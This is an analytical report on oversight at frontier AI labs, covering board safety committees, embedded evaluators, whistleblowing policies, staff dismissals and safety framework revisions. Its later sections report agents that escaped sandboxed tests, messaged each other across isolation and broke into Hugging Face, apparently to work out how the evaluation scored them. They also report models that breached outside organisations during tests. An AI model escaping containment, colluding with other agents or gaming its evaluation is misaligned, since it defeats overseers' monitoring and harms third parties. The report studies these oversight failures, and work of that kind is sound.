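The managers who decide whether a model passes its safety reviews also have to think about launch dates and competitors. A board committee can overrule them, while outside evaluators usually cannot but may be able to publish what they found. How useful either group is as a check depends on what it sees, when it sees it, whom it reports to and what it can stop.

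### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its safety committee soon after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, the members were Sam Altman, three other directors, the chief scientist and the heads of several safety and security teams. They had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and report to the board. Altman was therefore reviewing safeguards he was already responsible for.

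That September OpenAI replaced the group with four directors, none of them company executives. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. They could now delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* explained.

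Since the restructuring of October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter sits only on that board, but he has "full observation rights" at the company, including access to its board meetings and safety information, UNB reported. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), he said his remit ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

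The committee has delayed models. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that its members had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said their requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by lawyers and campaigners from two advocacy groups, quotes the trial transcript and accepts this as evidence that the committee's power is real. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, so his testimony shows that managers will wait when directors ask them, but not what would happen if managers refused. He did not identify the models or explain what worried the committee.

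The committee's weakness is that it learns mostly what senior managers choose to tell it. According to The Decoder, they brief it on safety evaluations before major releases. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. A director who suspects that a briefing has left something out would need an expert who could investigate.

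Timing is also a problem. The committee's formal remit includes model development, but briefings before launches would have missed the unreleased research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In May 2026, staff noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but they did not understand what this meant. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack in July. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. California has since sued OpenAI and the Foundation over the attack, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

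Most of the committee's members also have to reconcile their duties on the Foundation's board with those on the company's board. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on both. Delaware required a second such director, and OpenAI had until late October to name one. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards and ran companies that were OpenAI customers.

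### What the AI Safety Index says about governance

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collect public documents, press reports and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best.

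The experts grade against fixed standards, so a company cannot earn a good mark just by being better than its rivals. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, with a B worth 3.0 and a C worth 2.0, and averages them for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. OpenAI's grade is a C in the report's main table but a C+ in the text. The C is probably right, because the other companies' scores are all rounded down.

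Two domains bear on who can stop a model.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Reviewers' main point about authority or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | Has a responsible officer and outside reviews of its risk reports, but no independent audit of its evaluations |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | No clear decision-maker and no audit |
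| Meta | D+ | C- | Framework gives the board no power over deployment |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No published framework |
| xAI | F | D | No defined decision-maker, advisory body or auditor |
| Z.ai | F | D- | No published framework or clear governance structure |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No published framework |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns the company's structure and mandate, so Anthropic's B should not be read as a judgement of its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewers say more about decision-making power in their comments on safety frameworks. But the institute took its indicators for that domain from SaferAI, the organisation behind the twelve-company comparison by Stelling and colleagues, so the two assessments are not fully independent where they agree.

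The panel has a point of view as well. One reviewer founded Encode, whose staff helped write the Not For Private Gain report, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This doesn't make the criticisms wrong, and readers can check most of them against the companies' own documents. The cutoff date is a more practical limitation, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety teams.

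The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That alone would achieve less than it seems, because the same leaders appoint the group's members, and a member who expects to lose her seat for using a veto may not use it. Sending every disagreement between the group and the chief executive to Kolter's committee before launch might work better. The directors could still approve the release, but they would hear the objection first.

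### From short tests to embedded evaluators

Outside testers have usually had access to a model for a limited time and purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards. This testing can come too late to affect much. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had completed outside testing only after some period of broad internal use.

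Even a government tester may not see the version that customers get. Before the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own testing had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

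After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave outside investigators more access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days on site, and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents under investigation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through almost 3,900 a day. They instead gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

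Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a laboratory, would have more time and could see problems as they develop. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators and give them access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access".

### What OpenAI's assessors can see

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal.

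| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
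| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Access to technical material comes closest to the promise. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. METR can choose what to look for in the training run, which matters because an assessor limited to the company's questions is unlikely to find a problem the company has missed. Still, OpenAI acknowledged that the work was narrower than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment, including internal incidents.

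Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld a file it has never seen.

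Access to people falls much further short of what an employee has. Apollo can suggest staff to interview, but OpenAI must approve them. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning is unlikely to start that conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all.

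She also pointed out that no assessor can read the staff's Slack messages. OpenAI has ordinary reasons to protect these messages, which contain personal matters and trade secrets, but they may be the best record of what people knew and when. An assessor who wanted to find out why nobody acted on the agents' message board in May would learn more from that month's Slack messages than from interviews with approved staff in November.

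If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block a true statement when the relevant logs fall outside the agreed period. Apollo has one remedy, according to thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement or redacts evidence, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

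OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company would share what it learned. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

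Her description is fair for some of the technical work, especially METR's, but "employee-like" does not describe the programme as a whole. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently fired Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The programme could still grow into what Altman described. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second, roughly eight-week assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

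### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

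Unlike a small non-profit, Accenture has plenty of staff and could survive losing one client. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. But if Accenture wrote a severe report, it could lose the next evaluation contract and might also damage their joint business. This risk could affect an evaluation even if Accenture's managers never tell anyone to soften a finding, because they might choose a project leader who gets on well with the client.

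According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Declining is a sign of independence, but Goodfire's work still looks more like specialist help for OpenAI's researchers than an outside check on them, and the public should weigh its findings with that in mind.

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic supplied the access and could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An organisation that studies frontier models also needs access to later ones, and if it publishes something embarrassing, the company can choose a friendlier evaluator for the next model without breaking any agreement.

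Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. This would remove the payment, and the rule in the open letter would remove the side business. Under both arrangements, however, the company would still choose its assessor. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address some personal conflicts but also leave that choice with OpenAI. A stronger arrangement would have the laboratories pay into a common fund and let a separate body appoint assessors for terms that cover several models. No laboratory has volunteered for this, probably because it would have to accept assessors it had not chosen.

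### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

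OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its promise under the accord to allow independent assessments of its safety controls. The support is only partial, because, as thezvi points out, none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI is ahead of some of the other signatories in having a board safety committee. When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, Meta's framework gave its board no say over deployment, and xAI's described no oversight body. Either company could appoint three directors to a safety committee within a week, but giving them the right to halt a release, and staff who can find out what managers have not mentioned, would take longer and meet more resistance.

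## Staff who raise concerns

Directors and outside evaluators depend on what a company shows them, whereas its employees work with the models every day. An engineer may see a monitor fail, or learn that a colleague skipped a test, weeks before anyone writes it down. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that some severe risks could emerge long before a model's release, when only insiders can see them. According to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI staff had told executives about weaknesses in security and monitoring before some agents escaped their test environments. If that is right, staff noticed the problem in time, but their warning did not lead to a decision to fix it.

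An employee with a concern needs to know where to report it and to trust that she will keep her job. She also needs a way to report it without going through her manager, who may have caused the problem or have a launch date to meet. Someone also has to be responsible for answering her, because otherwise the company can accept every report without acting on it.

### The 2024 dispute over silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After her report, Altman apologised and OpenAI withdrew the terms. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, records that OpenAI also released former staff from their promises, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements and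 said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Whistleblower Network News took it as a sign that fear was keeping staff across the industry quiet. The signatories asked AI companies to:

- stop forbidding criticism about risks, or punishing it by withholding money people had earned
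- provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
- let staff criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed, and a secret can't be taken back once it is published. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason.

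That summer, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stopping staff from speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop them, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns.

### Reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

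OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. They can report anonymously through a service called the Integrity Line. OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as deliberately isolating a colleague, and lets staff go to regulators without telling the company first. AIWI judged it the most comprehensive such policy at any frontier company in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

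OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, staff may check on the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days after the case closes. A safety concern gets no deadline and no formal investigation. OpenAI's Compliance team checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

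The difference exists because an investigator can establish whether somebody took a bribe, but two competent researchers may look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe. OpenAI prefers staff to settle such questions in ordinary discussions, where people know the technical background. The weakness of this approach is that a decision can pass Compliance's check and still be wrong.

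Suppose an engineer finds that a monitor is missing some test runs. Her manager promises to fix it after the launch, but she thinks that is too late. The table shows how her report would move through OpenAI's procedure.

| Step | What the policy provides | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| She reports through the Integrity Line | Compliance can question her without learning her name | How many safety concerns arrive this way |
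| Compliance classifies the report | An intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct; other gaps are safety concerns | Who decides when the intention is unclear |
| Compliance consults experts | They check who made the decision and on what information | Who the experts are, and whether any of them work for her manager |
| Compliance closes the matter or passes it up | It can go to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee | How Compliance chooses, and how often a concern reaches directors |
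| Someone decides | No deadline | The decision and the reasons for it |
| Compliance replies to her | It tells her when the review has finished | Whether anything changed |

An employee who reports a safety gap should normally hear back within 30 days if her manager ignored a rule on purpose. If he overlooked the rule, she may wait much longer, although the danger is the same. Anonymity may not help her much, because if only four people know about the gap, her manager can probably guess who reported it.

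Anthropic's published procedure is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which were not public when the procedure appeared. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's system. Under the 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or could go to the board if they concerned the officer. The route to the board is essential because the officer also approves decisions that staff may want to challenge. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is useful because a junior engineer may be unsure what the policy requires and reluctant to accuse anyone.

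Other companies disclose less about their whistleblowing policies. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said its policy was private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer.

### What California's SB 53 protects

A company can rewrite its own policy, so employees are safer if the law protects them too. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew notes that US federal rules already forbid retaliation against people who report wrongdoing. But an AI company might do something very dangerous without breaking any law.

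Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but the danger does not have to be illegal. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a covered role with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

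The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. A covered engineer at OpenAI therefore has a legal right to regular updates, which the company does not promise in its own procedure for safety concerns. If she is punished and sues, she must first show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report.

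SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are not covered, and a product engineer who discovers a danger may not be either. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting something she reasonably believed was illegal. The Act also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, close to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent safety researchers.

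European law goes further on this point. OpenAI's policy states that the law may protect staff in the EU who go public after a report has not led to appropriate action in time, or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This comes fairly close to the fourth request in the 2024 letter, though the protection mainly covers breaches of EU law.

### An open letter and two resignations

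In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. Signers did not have to accuse their employer of breaking a rule. That probably helped the letter attract so many names, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what someone thinks of their own company.

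Jacob Coxon was much more direct when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described him as alarmed by three years at Anthropic, but that period included his time at OpenAI. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had spent only four months at Anthropic and left before he owned any of its shares.

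Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually make the company skip steps in its oversight. His resignation is therefore evidence of what an informed researcher expected, and much weaker evidence of anything Anthropic had done. A procedure for reporting policy breaches was little use to him because he objected to the race itself.

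In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger and Coxon held much the same view of the danger but reached opposite conclusions about whether to work at Anthropic.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained his resignation in The Atlantic that autumn. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wanted laboratories to hire such people and to develop new science to ensure that more capable models behave well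 when nobody is watching.

The gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack supports the first part of his argument, because engineers in aviation or nuclear power add further protections in case the first judgement is wrong. But those engineers can't supply the second part. A reactor engineer knows the physics of the core, whereas nobody can yet reliably predict what a new model will do. That is why Robinson told an interviewer that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one.

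Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team until the company disbanded it, agreed with much of Robinson's critique. In a reply reproduced by thezvi, he called its core "substantial and correct" and accepted that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. But while Robinson described a broken culture, Achiam described practices that had worked for the models of 2025 and were no longer sufficient. Robinson himself called the need for outside expertise new, so they disagree less about timing than about how much blame OpenAI deserves. Achiam probably overrates the older practices, since OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 even though some expert testers were uneasy about it.

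OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. It had done both that year. But Robinson complained about the people OpenAI hires and how fast they work, and pausing a model changes neither for long. His complaint would also be poorly suited to OpenAI's reporting procedure, because it didn't concern a single decision that Compliance could check.

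### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The inquiry that led to their dismissal reportedly began after a September article described a design in Astra that improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* names Ryan Greenblatt as the outside researcher OpenAI thought had received the information. Greenblatt had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

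Security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's account. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described publicly. The leaders denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and did not say what information was involved.

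The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation for firing them. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The three had been warning colleagues about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for this. Their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, quoted in Boston 25 News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

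In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thought the reasons given for the dismissals were probably a pretext, because the three people were given different reasons in simultaneous meetings. A single leak inquiry could explain both the timing and the different reasons, if the three had done different things. The reporting makes it likely that this inquiry was the immediate cause of the dismissals. It does not establish that anyone leaked a secret, since a disappearing message leaves no public record of its contents. It also does not rule out that managers were less forgiving because these three had been difficult.

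OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect. Even Anthropic, which agreed to let METR's staff work inside the company, tells its employees not to share model architectures with METR. But the researchers' warnings were partly about architectures, so they would have found it hard to discuss the danger with an outsider in any detail without coming close to revealing the secret. SB 53 might cover what the researchers told their managers, if the danger was serious enough, but it would not cover messages to Greenblatt.

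The dismissals may discourage other staff, whatever the motive. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid all of them. OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said he had removed the confidential parts. To reduce the uncertainty without revealing the secret, OpenAI could ask its board's Safety and Security Committee to review the evidence and publish a conclusion.

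### What departures can show

A resignation in protest is good evidence that the company did not resolve a disagreement to the employee's satisfaction. It deserves more attention than an anonymous complaint because the employee gave up a job over the issue. It does not show that the employee was right, or that they used the internal channels first.

People who leave are also an unrepresentative sample of staff. They may be more worried than their colleagues, or they may have savings and other job offers. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, though he suspected that many shared his view. Leaving a laboratory does not always mean rejecting the industry. Two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, later joined Anthropic.

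Staff who stay may disagree as strongly as those who leave. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* summarizes a November 2026 Axios report of arguments inside both companies, in which some researchers wanted to limit access to unreleased models and others wanted to stop further training. Wiblin argues that companies listen to such staff partly because they fear losing them. Outsiders can rarely see this influence, because when a researcher persuades her chief executive to postpone a launch, the public usually sees only a later launch. Two delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee became public because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit.

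Outsiders cannot tell whether managers act on an employee's concerns or politely disregard them, which protects companies that ignore their critics. Companies could publish how many safety concerns staff raised each year, how long the answers took, how many concerns reached the board and how many changed a decision. The largest developers should already have much of this information, because SB 53 requires them to send reports from covered staff to their directors every quarter. A low number of concerns could mean that staff had few worries or that they were afraid to report them. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the company would help to show which.

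## How incidents, competition and law change the rules

When staff or outside evaluators find a weakness, a company can preserve the lesson by writing it into its safety framework. But companies also rewrite their frameworks, sometimes more than once a year. OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document", which is reasonable for rules about models it had not yet built. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is correcting a rule or backing away from it.

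Incidents, competition and law explain many of the important revisions to laboratories' rules. An incident can expose a danger that the rules didn't cover, a rival can make a rule harder to keep, and a new law can make a voluntary practice mandatory.

### Three years of revisions

The table lists the main versions of three companies' frameworks. The last column is an interpretation, since companies seldom describe their own revisions as looser.

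| Date | Framework | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, 1.0 | Tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels and promised to pause if safeguards fell behind | First version |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Beta | Rated four kinds of risk from Low to Critical | First version |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Introduced Critical Capability Levels | First version |
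| October 2024 | Anthropic, 2.0 | Separated thresholds from safeguards, and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three | Looser on timing |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Recommended a level of security for each threshold and addressed deceptive models | Tighter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, 2.1 | Added a weapons threshold and split the one for AI research | Change of scope |
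| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Dropped persuasion, added safeguards against misaligned models in internal use, and added a clause about competitors | Change of scope; tighter on internal use, looser on competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, 2.2 | Excluded some sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Added harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some internal use | Tighter, with wider scope |
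| February 2026 | Anthropic, 3.0 | Removed the pause pledge and added Risk Reports and dated safety goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic, later revisions | Reworded the threshold for AI research | Change of scope |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Put legal duties in a separate document | Change of scope |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind, latest version | Added a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels | Tighter |

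OpenAI promised another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 but does not appear to have published one by the start of December.

The companies have mostly added risks to watch and reports to write. The rules they have loosened tend to concern deadlines, security and stopping, which are harder to honour. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in a May 2025 revision that took effect eight days before the company first applied ASL-3. Defending a model against a skilled insider is extremely hard, so the narrower standard may have been more honest. But when a company changes a standard days before it has to meet it, outsiders will naturally suspect that it fitted the rule to its existing security.

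### The 2025 warning and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI described the danger behind the Hugging Face attack about 15 months before it happened. In the cybersecurity section of its April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model able to act alone for long periods might bypass the company's monitoring or its sandboxing, which isolates the model from other computer systems. The company could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. This was a clear advance on the 2023 version, which had only one sentence on alignment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

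With the warning, OpenAI included a rule that it would need strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, Fortune reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

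The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support because it mentions the two abilities together when it describes the risk, but it does not repeat the condition in the requirement. Five months before the attack, OpenAI chose the narrower of two possible readings of its own warning.

Even the broad reading left a gap, because the rule covered large-scale internal use and the attack happened during a test. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, apparently to work out how the evaluation scored them. Inc. Russia reports that the task was almost impossible, and that OpenAI blamed an unusual mix of test conditions, a very persistent model and interaction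 between agents.

The organisational failure began well before July. OpenAI had its own written warning, staff had noticed the messages between agents in May, and employees had reportedly complained about weak monitoring. Any of these could have led someone to the unmonitored tests, but nobody seems to have connected them and acted in time.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

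### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters on tasks where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then set up a more restricted way to run code and checked each piece of work before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

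Some of the repairs were ordinary security work. OpenAI reduced the permanent permissions held by staff and systems, removed shared services that attackers might exploit, and began improving its security logs. It moved safety and alignment research to the secured systems first, which was sensible because the pause would otherwise have delayed researchers who were trying to end the need for it.

By November, OpenAI had cut its research systems off from the internet with several layers of isolation and was using teams of its strongest models to attack them continuously. OpenAI said the incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, so it also monitors far more of its models' work than before.

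Business Today reported that when OpenAI replayed the July attack, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. Preventing the breach would still have required someone to act on the alert, which the replay could not test.

In the incident of 20 September, a person began reviewing the alert after three minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. If they had been equally slow in July, they would have stopped the agents roughly three hours after the escape, with more than a day to spare. A faster attack might have succeeded, which is a good argument for the 35-second shutdown system that OpenAI has since built.

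OpenAI changed its written rules much more slowly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company promised on 18 August to update its Preparedness Framework. The existing framework already said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Two weeks after the promise, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the old version.

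The delay would matter more if OpenAI had also delayed the safeguards. Engineers may reasonably want to see what works before they write it into policy. But until OpenAI publishes the new version, it can reduce the monitoring or reopen internet access without breaking its framework. Monitoring is expensive, so managers will have a reason to cut it once memories of the attack fade.

### Anthropic's incidents

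Ten days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests dated back to April. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

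At least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure. Both companies had relied on a test environment to keep hacking practice away from real systems, and both environments failed to do so. The cases differ mainly in scale, since Anthropic reported nothing like hundreds of agents joining one attack.

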